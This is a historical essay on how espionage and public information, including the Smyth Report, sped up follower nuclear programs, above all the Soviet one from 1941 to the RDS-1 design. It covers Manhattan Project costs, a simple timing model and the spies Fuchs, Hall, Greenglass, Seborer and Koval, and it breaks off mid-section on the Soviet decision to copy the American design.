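# Espionage, Knowledge of Feasibility and the Speed of Follower Nuclear Programs

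## What a follower program must build, and how information can save time

A follower program is a national effort to build a nuclear weapon after another country has done so. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan in August. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the United Kingdom in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. All four had at least knowledge of feasibility, meaning they knew a working weapon existed, whether or not they knew how the Americans had made it.

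The Soviet Union had much more information. Its spies passed on American designs, and Soviet engineers followed one of them in RDS-1, the bomb they exploded on 29 August 1949. But the country still had to mine uranium and build reactors and separation plants. How much time a follower saves by learning from others depends on which part of the work is delaying it. A stolen bomb design helps with design work but does little for a country that is still looking for uranium ore.

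### Fission and the chain reaction

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium nuclei break into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons strike them. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks, and Frisch named the process fission. The pieces weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass appears as energy.

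One fission releases very little energy by everyday standards, but it also releases neutrons, usually two, which can split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. If each fission causes two more, the count runs 1, 2, 4, 8, and passes 10<sup>24</sup> after eighty doublings. Operators hold the reaction steady in a reactor, so that each fission causes on average one more, while in a bomb it grows until the material blows itself apart. If the piece of material is too small, too many neutrons escape through its surface to sustain the reaction. The smallest amount that can sustain it is called the critical mass.

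A country that wants a bomb has to make one of two fissile materials, uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium from the ground will not work because more than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain such a reaction. Only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. (The two are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons.) Plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified in February 1941, hardly exists in nature.

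### Two routes to fissile material

Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235 by separating it from uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so chemists cannot dissolve one and leave the other. Their masses differ by little more than one percent, and every method the Americans tried in the 1940s exploited that difference. The electromagnetic method sends charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. In gaseous diffusion, a uranium gas passes through a porous barrier, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more readily. Centrifuges spin the gas, and thermal diffusion uses a hot wall and a cold one. A single step usually achieves very little, so a plant has to repeat it many times or run many machines side by side. With one laboratory instrument of 1940, separating a single gram of uranium-235 would have taken 27,000 years, according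 to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy.

The other route uses the plentiful uranium-238. Engineers build a production reactor, in which a moderator surrounds natural uranium. The moderator is a substance such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons, making them more likely to split uranium-235. Some uranium-238 nuclei absorb neutrons and then decay into plutonium-239. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two, which is far easier than enrichment. But the fuel coming out of the reactor is so radioactive that operators have to work by remote control behind thick concrete.

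The choice of material also affected how hard the bomb was to design. Enriched uranium could be used in a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another and which American designers found comparatively easy. Reactor-made plutonium starts reacting too early for that method, so it needed implosion, in which explosives squeeze the core. Implosion was one of the hardest technical problems of the project. Choosing plutonium therefore made the bomb harder to design, although it reduced the industrial work.

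### What the first bombs took

The American effort began slowly. President Roosevelt set up a uranium committee in October 1939, and its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000. Roosevelt approved the development of a bomb in January 1942. In September, Army General Leslie Groves took command of what became the Manhattan Project. On 2 December, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, and on 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants.

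The Manhattan Project enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced plutonium at Hanford, Washington, and designed the bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where work began in April 1943. Construction of the first Hanford reactor began in August 1943, and the reactor started up in September 1944. Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium in February 1945 and tested an implosion bomb on 16 July. The test came about two and a half years after the plants were approved and about six and a half years after fission was discovered.

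The Manhattan Project employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Ord puts the total labor at around 220,000 person-years, about two thirds of it in construction. Scientists were a small part of the workforce, perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 over the whole project.

The best record of the Manhattan Project's costs is the table in the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, which covers spending to the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* reproduces it. The table below groups the entries and rounds the figures.

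| What the money paid for | Million dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three uranium enrichment plants, Oak Ridge | 1,005 | 53% |
| Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities | 156 | 8% |
| Pilot reactor and laboratories, Oak Ridge | 27 | 1% |
| Reactors and plutonium separation, Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Uranium and other special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
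| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Total | 1,890 | |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together took 84 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending. With raw materials and heavy water included, fissile material accounted for about 90 percent. Los Alamos took 4 percent. Using the same figures, Alex Wellerstein calculates that nearly three quarters of the money went into building plants and a quarter into running them (Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*). These figures suggest that the Americans were mostly paying for a production system, and that the first three bombs were its early output.

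The Manhattan Project was not a crushing burden for the United States. In its peak year it took 0.4 percent of gross domestic product and 1 percent of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The same plants would have strained a smaller or war-damaged economy much more. Industrial capacity is what matters for a follower, meaning the mines, factories, reactors, separation plants and trained workers it needs to make fissile material. The Americans could draw on firms such as DuPont, Westinghouse and General Electric that already knew how to build at that scale.

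However, a task's share of the cost does not show how long it took. Design was cheap but still occupied Los Alamos for more than two years. Ord similarly argues that dollar figures understate the importance of tasks that depended on insight, because scientists cost little to hire but no government could quickly get more of the best ones.

### Four kinds of information

A follower can learn several different things from a country that has already succeeded, and each of them bears on different tasks.

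Knowledge of feasibility mostly affects when a government starts and how much it commits. Before 1945 nobody could be sure that spending on a program would produce a bomb. Fermi thought in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb", and in late 1942 DuPont's managers rated the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 as low. Ord compares this to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays whether or not they win. The news that a bomb works is only "a single bit of information", but a government that has it knows that a large enough bid will win something.

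The Americans also benefited from a weaker version of this. In July 1941 a British group, the MAUD Committee, reported that a uranium bomb was possible and could be ready in about two years. Gosling credits the report with turning the American program around. The report was an estimate rather than a demonstration, and Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than forty times what it had predicted. It also went unused at first, because Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, filed it away without showing it to the scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly over from Britain to find out why nobody had answered.

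Knowledge about the choice of route, meaning which methods work well enough to be worth building, can shorten the time needed to make fissile material and save a great deal of money. In May 1942 the American planners could not tell which of four candidate processes was best, so they recommended pursuing all four. They dropped the centrifuge that November, after repeated mechanical failures. They also paid for heavy water plants in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors, but made little use of the heavy water during the war. In June 1944 Groves ordered a thermal diffusion plant to feed slightly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic machines, although the planners had passed over that method in 1940.

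A program without American resources could not hedge like this, so one wrong measurement could close off a route. German scientists wrongly concluded that graphite was a poor moderator and were left depending on heavy water, which was scarce. A few words telling them that graphite worked could have corrected the mistake, without any design information. But the leader's choice may not be the best one. Small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made the centrifuge work after the war, and it turned out to be by far the most efficient way to enrich uranium.

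Explicit knowledge is knowledge that can be written down, such as a bomb design, a measured constant or the plans of a plant. Most obviously, it can shorten weapon design. Plans for reactors and separation plants can also shorten the time needed to obtain fissile material, but only the part spent designing the plants. Most of the labor in the American project was construction, which a follower with perfect drawings would still have had to do. The drawings would also have been hard to get from open sources. The US government published an account of the project's physics in August 1945, but as Wellerstein notes, the official accounts left out the harder chemistry, metallurgy and engineering.

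Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and that documents do not convey. It affects how long it takes to get a finished plant running properly. When operators started the first unit of the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge in the autumn of 1943, tanks leaked, welds failed, staff made frequent mistakes, and dirt in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut it down in December. The second unit did little better, and the first four did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Gosling blames the decision to skip a pilot plant. At the gaseous diffusion plant, the problem was the barrier. Everyone understood what it had to do, but for a long time nobody could manufacture it to the required quality. A follower could shorten this phase by hiring people who had been through it. It is harder to say how far documents can replace such people, a question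 that studies of tacit knowledge address.

### A simple model of the test date

Designers can work on a bomb while builders put up the plants, so the two times do not simply add. A rough model is:

*test date = start date + the longer of (material time, design time) + time for final assembly and testing*

Material time is how long the program takes from its start to get enough fissile material for one bomb, and design time is how long it takes from its start to have a design ready for that material. The longer of the two is on the critical path, the chain of tasks whose total length determines when the program finishes. Shortening a task that is not on that path does not make the program finish sooner.

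Project managers use much more detailed versions of the same idea. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) modeled a first weapons program as an industrial project running from refined ore to final assembly. It estimated the time, labor, energy and money needed for each task, under normal and hurried conditions, and then computed the earliest date the whole project could finish. It also modeled a country that steals highly enriched uranium metal and so skips many of the steps.

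A hypothetical country needs five years to make its material, four years to design a bomb, and half a year for final assembly and testing. If it makes the material and designs the bomb at the same time, it tests after five and a half years. If a spy delivers a design that cuts design time to two years, the designers finish three years before the material is ready instead of one. This saves them a lot of work, but the test still comes after five and a half years.

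Suppose instead that the country would have spent eighteen months on a separation method that does not work, but someone tells it at the outset which method does. Material time falls by those eighteen months, to three and a half years. Design, at four years, is now the longer task, so the test comes after four and a half years, only one year earlier than without the tip.

| Invented case | Material | Design | Assembly and test | Total, years |
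|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside information | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Stolen design | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Right route from the start | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Both | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |

The design alone saves nothing and the route alone saves one year, but together they save a year and a half (last row). So when estimating the effect of espionage, there is no single correct value for the design, because the time it saves depends on what else the country knew.

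Material is not always the longer branch. In the Manhattan Project, material and design seem to have taken about the same time. The Americans used a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb within three days of each other, although the uranium bomb was hard mainly because of its material and the plutonium bomb mainly because of its design. Ord attributes this timing partly to coincidence and partly to managers who moved money toward whatever was falling behind. The plutonium came late. According to the Department of Energy, shipments to Los Alamos grew through the spring and summer of 1945, with production rising fivefold between April and May alone. A follower with weaker industry would probably have a longer material branch than the Americans did, but this needs checking in each case.

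### Where the model is too simple

Material and design are linked, although the formula treats them as separate, because a bomb's design determines how much fissile material it needs. American theorists roughly doubled their estimate of that amount in 1942, then warned in July 1943 that a bomb would need three times as much as they had thought. Groves responded by doubling the size of the electromagnetic plant. A more efficient design reduces the amount needed. After the July 1945 test, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, proposed reworking the uranium meant for the gun-type bomb into several implosion bombs. Wellerstein reports that Groves refused because it would have taken time.

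A stolen design can shorten material time, though perhaps not by much. If the invented country spends four of its five years building the plant and one accumulating material, a design that needs half as much material saves six months. Building the plant still takes four years, unless the country can also make do with a smaller one.

Material affects design too. Los Alamos had planned a gun-type plutonium bomb until 1944, when measurements on samples from the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge showed that the design would not work. In July the laboratory abandoned it and reorganized around implosion. It could not have settled the question without the samples. A follower that learned the result from the Americans could start on implosion before it had any plutonium of its own. This is one of the clearer ways explicit data could save design time.

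The two branches also compete for people and money. If a country with few good physicists receives a bomb design, it can move some of them to reactors, which may shorten material time even though the design contains nothing about reactors. A program can also shorten material time by putting more resources into critical tasks. Harney and colleagues allow this in their imaginary program, and Groves did it constantly, building production plants before the research was finished.

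Finally, information can change when a program starts, and knowledge of feasibility may matter more here than any drawing. A program that starts a year earlier finishes a year earlier, whichever branch is longer. A government that is sure of success may also spend far more. The United States spent over a hundred times as much in its three years of serious commitment as in the three years before. The time saved by information is the gap between the date of the actual test and the counterfactual date, when the program would have succeeded without the information. If the information also persuaded the government to begin in earnest, estimating the counterfactual date requires guessing when, or whether, it would otherwise have done so.

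## The Soviet Union, 1941 to 1945: secret reports and a small laboratory

Soviet leaders had good information about the atomic bomb for nearly four years before they put serious resources into building one. A British report reached Moscow in autumn 1941 and much more intelligence followed, but in early 1945 the whole Soviet project still employed perhaps a thousand people. Stalin turned this research effort into an industrial one only after Hiroshima. It is not obvious why he waited, since he already knew what the Americans were building.

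### What Soviet physicists knew by 1941

Most of the leading figures in the Soviet project came from the Leningrad Physical-Technical Institute. Its director, Abram Ioffe, opened a nuclear physics department in December 1932 and within a year handed it to Igor Kurchatov, then aged 30. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, describes a field that was poorly paid and short of equipment but of world standard. Several Soviet physicists had worked in Cambridge, and another Leningrad institute had built the first cyclotron in Europe. (A cyclotron accelerates charged particles for nuclear experiments.)

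Soviet physicists took up fission as soon as they heard of it. In 1939 and 1940 two young theorists, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, worked out the conditions for a chain reaction. Drawing on their results, Kurchatov told a conference in 1940 that engineers could achieve one with either natural uranium and heavy water as the moderator, or enriched uranium and ordinary water. In the same year Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron.

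Khariton and Zeldovich then estimated the critical mass of a uranium-235 bomb and found that it was small, far below the tons other physicists had expected. The German invasion kept them from publishing this estimate. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, points out that they had started from a published article by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham. Peierls and Otto Frisch had used the same article in 1940 for the calculation that led to the British program. So Soviet physicists got the central idea from open literature, about a year after their British counterparts.

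They had no domestic supply of uranium, however, and the government took little interest. In 1940 three physicists in Kharkov sent the defense commissariat a proposal for a uranium bomb. Khariton later judged that it had nothing to do with a real bomb. Maslov, one of the three, tried again in February 1941. His *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged the government to start a military program, although leading Moscow scientists had criticized the idea. Most physicists thought practical uses of atomic energy were at least 15 or 20 years away.

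A. M. Petrosyants, a senior official of the later project, claimed in 1995 that without the invasion the Soviet army could have had nuclear weapons within a couple of years. Shamberg dismisses this as patriotic feeling, which seems right because the country had not yet found its uranium. Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, argue more modestly that Soviet physicists rather than spies were responsible for the first Soviet bomb. Khariton was the bomb's chief designer and had a stake in the matter. Still, the pre-war work supports him in part, because it shows that the people who later read the intelligence were able to judge it.

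Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, and nuclear research largely stopped. The institutes moved east, and Kurchatov went to the Black Sea to protect warships against magnetic mines.

### The MAUD report in Moscow

The MAUD Committee, whose report strongly influenced the American program, finished its work in July 1941. A Soviet spy in London soon had access to the report. Holloway identifies the spy as John Cairncross, and Shamberg as Donald Maclean. Both men belonged to the Cambridge Five, a group of well-placed Britons who worked for Soviet intelligence. By about 10 October the NKVD, the Soviet security police, had a summary of the report in Moscow.

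In the same month Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, briefed Roosevelt on the British findings, and Roosevelt told him to press on. Holloway gives two reasons why the Soviet government did nothing at that point. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a bomb that might be ready in three years could not help stop it. Lavrentii Beria, who ran the NKVD, also suspected a trap, because the material from the Cambridge spies seemed too good.

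Western governments gave the Soviet Union a clue to their bomb work by keeping their scientists quiet. Flerov noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly inferred, without help from spies, that all three countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to say so. An NKVD intelligence officer, Leonid Kvasnikov, had noticed the same gap and asked Soviet agents abroad to find out why.

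Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit the secret reports with overturning the assumption that a bomb was out of reach for the foreseeable future. At first, though, this change of view led only to a feasibility study. On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order, drafted by Ioffe, to resume uranium research and report by the following April on whether a bomb was possible. According to a 1943 progress report to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov (*Report of Secretariat of Council of People's Commissars of USSR*, Wilson Center Digital Archive), designers had delivered the plans for an experimental centrifuge two months late, and nobody had yet built the other separation device. The laboratory had not received its two lathes because the Academy of Sciences had never sent in the order form.

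In autumn 1942 Kurchatov first saw the intelligence, which included a Russian translation of the MAUD report. On 27 November he wrote to Molotov that the Soviet Union should greatly expand its uranium work, and he proposed a special committee chaired by Molotov, with leading scientists among its members. The government did not create the committee, but in February 1943 it made Kurchatov scientific leader of the project, with Molotov supervising.

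### What changed in March 1943

Kurchatov read the foreign material critically, comparing it with Soviet results. He set out his conclusions in two handwritten letters to Mikhail Pervukhin, the deputy premier who handled the project day to day. Khariton and the physicist Yuri Smirnov later published extracts from the letters, which the online library Libmonster reprints.

The first letter, of 7 March, ran to fourteen pages. Some of the intelligence only confirmed what Kurchatov already knew, such as Frisch's observation of the spontaneous fission that Flerov and Petrzhak had discovered. Such confirmation has some value, because a team that trusts a result does not have to measure it again. Kurchatov doubted other parts, some of them important, and was surprised that Western physicists preferred gaseous diffusion to the centrifuge. The centrifuge did prove better in the long run, but his laboratory's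 main plan that spring still named diffusion and electromagnetic separation, perhaps because the Americans were pursuing them.

The second letter, of 22 March, dealt with plutonium. Kurchatov had noticed what he called "fragmentary remarks" in the intelligence suggesting that a reactor could use uranium-238 as well as uranium-235, and that a product left in its fuel might replace uranium-235 in a bomb. He went back to articles on elements heavier than uranium that American physicists had published in *Physical Review* in the summer of 1940, and worked out the plutonium route to a bomb from them. Theory predicted that the new element, which he called eka-osmium, would sustain a chain reaction as uranium-235 does. A country that took this route would not have to separate isotopes for either the reactor or the bomb.

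Soviet physicists had studied natural-uranium reactors before the war, with both heavy water and carbon as moderators. The new idea was to use such a reactor to make bomb material. From it, Kurchatov learned of a route to the bomb that suited a country badly equipped for isotope separation.

It is hard to say how much time the hint saved. The American articles were public, and a physicist as able as Kurchatov might well have made the connection unaided. But he had not done so in almost three years, though he had spent about half of that time on war work. He also could not test the idea, because his laboratory had no plutonium until it started its cyclotron in September 1944, and then only traces. According to Holloway, Soviet scientists learned plutonium's nuclear properties from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined Los Alamos in 1944 and spied for Moscow.

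Kurchatov valued the intelligence highly. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) quotes him telling Pervukhin that it had allowed his team "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. But secrecy limited its use. He could not tell most of his colleagues where the information came from, so he proposed promising lines of research and mentioned ideas in seminars, and his colleagues then did the research themselves. Many of them attributed his suggestions to remarkable intuition. Such hints can spare a team from dead ends, but the team still has to do most of the work on the right approach.

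### A laboratory with 74 employees

Kurchatov's new institute, Laboratory No. 2 of the Academy of Sciences, opened in Moscow in April 1943. It started with one gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes, 30,000 rubles and ten apartments, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). Shamberg counts only 74 employees at the end of April 1944, including 25 scientists and 31 support staff. Kovalchuk et al. put the number at 100 for the same year.

 

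The Manhattan Project reached its peak two months later, when it employed roughly 1,700 times as many people as Shamberg counts. The real gap was somewhat smaller, because other Soviet institutes were also working on uranium.

Kurchatov kept asking for more than he got. In July 1943 he told Molotov that the country needed to accumulate 100 tons of uranium during 1944 and 1945, but the government's plan for 1944 called for half a ton of uranium metal. Even getting one employee was hard. Kurchatov (1943), in *On the Necessity of Demobilizing V.M. Kelman*, asked Pervukhin on 1 April to help get the researcher out of the army. The army did not release Kelman until December 1945.

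In September 1944 Kurchatov spent a month on a first study of about 3,000 pages of new intelligence and then appealed to Beria. Kurchatov (1944), in *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, described a foreign effort on a scale never seen in the history of science, while the situation at home "remains completely unsatisfactory", especially in raw materials and isotope separation. He also complained that the work had no unified leadership and that the organizations involved underestimated its importance.

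That December the State Defense Committee, the small wartime cabinet under Stalin, gave Beria responsibility for uranium. Work sped up only slightly. In May 1945, after Germany had surrendered, Beria and Kurchatov asked for another 400 people for the laboratory, including support staff.

### Why the reports had so little effect

The war may be enough to explain why the Soviet project stayed small in 1941 and 1942. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa told Molotov that the bomb was a matter for the future and not a weapon of this war. Kurchatov had similar doubts and wondered whether he should be working on it at all. The war is a weaker explanation for the later years. By the time Kurchatov appealed to Beria, the Red Army had retaken most of the country, and the modest request of May 1945 came after victory in Europe.

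Distrust of the intelligence lasted longer. According to Carnegie Quarterly, a Soviet intelligence officer recalled that Beria had suspected disinformation from the beginning and thought the enemy wanted to lure the country into huge spending on work with no future. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who write for the institute that grew out of Laboratory No. 2, say that Beria treated the reports with the utmost care. These accounts could both be true, since Beria might have read every report carefully and still suspected a trap. More intelligence might not have reassured him, because Kurchatov could confirm that the physics was sound but could not prove that the Americans were really spending so much or that their plants would work.

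Stalin also doubted that a bomb could be so destructive. His doubt was understandable, since even DuPont's managers had doubted the plutonium plant they were about to build. The United States could withstand the failure of its project, but a Soviet project would have taken steel, power and engineers from an army fighting for survival. If the Americans failed, the Soviet Union would have lost nothing by waiting.

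Poor management made things worse. Khariton and Smirnov thought Molotov an ineffective supervisor, and Shamberg reports that Kurchatov openly said he was dissatisfied. Poor management can explain missing lathes, but it hardly explains why the project had only a thousand people. The war was probably the main reason for its small size until 1943, and distrust and doubt probably mattered more after that.

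### The decree of 20 August 1945

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that created a Special Committee with Beria as chairman. Its nine members included Georgii Malenkov, who ran the Communist Party apparatus; Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of state planning; and Boris Vannikov, who had run munitions production during the war. Kurchatov and Kapitsa were the only scientists.

The committee was responsible for everything from prospecting for uranium, at home and in Eastern Europe, to producing the bomb, and every ministry had to obey its orders. The decree set up the First Chief Directorate under the committee, with Vannikov in charge, to manage the laboratories and plants. No other office could interfere with the directorate, or even ask what it was doing, without special permission. The decree also gave Beria control of all atomic espionage, so he now controlled both the information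 and the industry that was to use it. As head of the NKVD, he could also supply prisoners for construction. In September the committee added a bureau to translate and process the incoming documents.

Kurchatov had asked for a special committee almost three years earlier, though he had wanted a different kind. Kapitsa soon complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score, and by December Kapitsa had left the committee. Kurchatov stayed and got the resources he wanted. In January 1946 Stalin told him that small-scale work was a waste of time and that he should proceed "on a Russian scale", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov* (1946).

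### Proof that it worked, or fear of what it could do

Stalin knew about the American project before the bombing of Hiroshima. Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb around 10 July, and the test took place on 16 July. On 24 July, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet participants recalled in their memoirs that Stalin then spoke of speeding up the Soviet project. If they remembered correctly, he had begun to react before the bombing of Hiroshima.

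Hiroshima still seems to have come as a shock. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Stalin brought forward his attack on Japan by 48 hours because he feared the war would end before he could join it. Holloway has seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan to bomb Japan. According to the Carnegie Quarterly article on his earlier book, however, Fuchs reported that the Americans would use the bomb there if the test succeeded. Perhaps he did, and the leadership gave his report as little attention as it had given earlier warnings.

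The bombing proved that an atomic bomb was feasible, and it made the thousands of pages of secret reports in Moscow much more believable, since they could no longer be dismissed as disinformation. It also changed the balance of power. Stalin feared that the Americans would use their monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement, and he wanted his own bomb to prevent that.

The order of events suggests that this fear mattered more, but the dates are too close together to separate the two motives. If proof that the bomb worked had been enough, Stalin could have set up the committee right after the July test or his conversation with Truman. But the decree came less than four weeks after that conversation, and it is unclear when he accepted that the test had succeeded. The motives also reinforced each other, since fear of an American monopoly was a reason to spend heavily only if a Soviet bomb was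 likely to work.

Whichever motive was stronger, Stalin was reacting to public news. Without spies, the Soviet Union would still have learned of Hiroshima on the same day, and would probably have begun its crash program at about the same time. But it would have begun with less than Kurchatov had by August 1945, when he had a small trained staff, a plan built around plutonium, and a description of the American implosion bomb.

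## The first Soviet bomb: a stolen design checked and copied

The description of the implosion bomb came from Los Alamos, where at least four people spied for the Soviet Union. A fifth spy worked at two other Manhattan Project sites. The five held very different jobs, and the evidence of what they passed on ranges from a written confession to a lawyer's remark.

### What each spy supplied

Klaus Fuchs was the most important of them, and his case is the best documented. A communist who had fled Germany, he was working on the British bomb project in 1941 when he offered his services to the Soviet embassy in London. The Los Alamos historian Alan Carr (2020) writes in *Oscar Seborer* that Fuchs had unusual access because, as a senior theoretical physicist, he could attend technical meetings across the laboratory, and that he was one of the few people who thoroughly understood implosion. He had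 also worked on the theory of the gaseous diffusion plant, so he could report on both the weapon and the production of its material.

Fuchs confessed in 1950, and a surviving Soviet intelligence report based on his information describes the plutonium bomb that the Americans tested in July 1945. David Holloway, writing for the Cold War International History Project (1994), says that Kurchatov and Khariton based RDS-1 on this report. A Russian history journal was about to publish the report in 1992, but the atomic ministry had the issue withdrawn, saying that publication might breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

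The physicist Theodore Hall was about 19 when he looked for a Soviet contact in New York in October 1944. His first report covered the scientists at Los Alamos and the basic science of implosion, according to the Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque. American codebreakers identified him from Soviet cables in 1949, as The Nation recounts, but the government never prosecuted him and did not release the cables until 1995. In 1997, Hall admitted his guilt in guarded terms. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that Hall sent secrets to Moscow before Fuchs did. That can only be true of the work at Los Alamos, because Fuchs had been in touch with Soviet intelligence since 1941.

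David Greenglass, an army machinist, worked in the division that made the explosive parts of the bomb. He too confessed. Carr considers his information useful but narrow, because a machinist saw only the parts he helped to make.

Oscar Seborer, a soldier who had studied electrical engineering, arrived at Los Alamos on 21 December 1944 and stayed until 1946. His name became public only when Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, reconstructed the case from FBI files. In 1955 Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had been the go-between for Seborer and a Soviet contact, told a friend in a written note that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". Needleman then burned the note, but the friend was an FBI informant. Needleman's statement is good evidence that Seborer was a spy but weak evidence of what he supplied, because Needleman was not a scientist.

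In January 2020 *The New York Times* suggested that Seborer probably knew more about the bomb than the other three spies at Los Alamos. Carr rejects this. Seborer's group worked on the circuit that fired the detonators, and a junior technician would have had little chance to see much else. According to Shamberg, Soviet designers had intelligence on the bomb's nuclear charge but none on how to detonate it, the subject Seborer knew best. If Shamberg is right, either Seborer never delivered that material or it never reached the designers.

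George Koval worked on the American bomb project, though never at Los Alamos. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents, and returned to the United States as an officer of Soviet military intelligence. The US Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge in August 1944 as a radiation safety officer. In June 1945 it moved him to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that was developing the bomb's polonium component, which helps start the chain reaction. The Nuclear Museum reports that he met his Soviet contact regularly until early 1946 to pass on details of the polonium work. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, historians began to revise their accounts to include him after President Putin named him publicly in November 2007. Much of the evidence for the value of his reports comes from the service that employed him, so it calls for some caution.

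Accounts also differ on when the design reached Soviet physicists. In *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, an interview with Khariton, Higgins writes that detailed sketches arrived on Khariton's desk shortly before the American test of July 1945. Shamberg quotes Khariton and Smirnov as dating the arrival to the second half of that year. Both could be true if the material came in batches, which it probably did, since Fuchs also reported the results of the test.

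### What the Smyth Report added

Some of the most useful information was public. Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. General Groves allowed it because he thought the broad outline would soon leak anyway and only the details needed protecting. The Smyth Report described which methods of making fissile material had worked, and roughly how, but omitted implosion.

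Much of the Smyth Report confirmed what Kurchatov had already read in the intelligence. It was more useful to people who had not seen that intelligence, because he could not show secret reports to thousands of engineers but could give them a published book. The historian Michael Gordin describes how the project used it as a checklist of problems in separating isotopes and as a primer for newly drafted staff. The Russian translation circulated so widely that the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read a copy in a labor camp and later lectured on it to his cellmates in a Moscow prison.

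In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the Russian translation with the two American editions and found that the translators had worked with great care. The army had printed about 1,000 copies in August 1945, and Princeton University Press published a tidier edition in September. The Princeton edition omitted a sentence revealing that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had very nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from operating. (Some fission products absorb neutrons and weaken the chain reaction.) The Russian translators used the Princeton edition as their main text, yet their version includes the missing sentence word for word. They had evidently compared the editions, so the deletion could only have drawn their attention to the sentence. Even without a solution, the warning would have been useful to a team planning its first production reactor.

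The Smyth Report also reduced the value of later espionage. In November 1945 Beria's officers took the Soviet physicist Yakov Terletsky to Copenhagen with 22 questions for Niels Bohr, who had advised the Manhattan Project. Holloway concludes that Bohr's answers did not go beyond what Smyth had published three months earlier.

### Checking the design

Kurchatov received all the intelligence. With special permission he passed parts of it to Khariton and a few others, according to Shamberg. The other designers did not learn until the 1990s that they had been following an American model. Khariton gave them general instructions, and they had to justify their choice of each component themselves.

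This secrecy wasted effort, but it also gave Kurchatov a fairly independent test of the intelligence. If a group reached the same figure as the Americans without having seen theirs, he had good reason to trust both.

He needed such tests because the material was incomplete and might have been false. Khariton told Higgins that the physicists had sketches but not all the calculations behind them, so they had to repeat the American work "to make sure it was not disinformation". Georgii Flerov, who had noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, supervised the research on critical mass. The team did not settle how much plutonium the bomb needed until July 1948, when it had finished its own experiments.

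Fuchs and Hall both described the implosion design to Moscow, which helped to rule out a deception. American counterintelligence might have fed false plans to one of them, but deceiving both consistently would have been much harder. Their agreement could not show that the design was correct, because both were describing the work of the same laboratory and would have passed on its mistakes. The July 1945 test showed that the American bomb worked, but the Soviet team still had to find out whether its sketches were complete and whether parts made in Soviet factories would behave the same way. Gordin thinks this checking used up the time the stolen design had saved.

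### Why the leadership chose to copy

In 1945 the Soviet physicists who had seen the American design argued about what to do with it. Higgins reports that they were already working on their own design and were reluctant to set it aside. Pyotr Kapitsa objected most strongly. In November, shortly before he left the Special Committee, he complained to Stalin that the project was merely trying everything the Americans had done, even though the American approach was slow and expensive.

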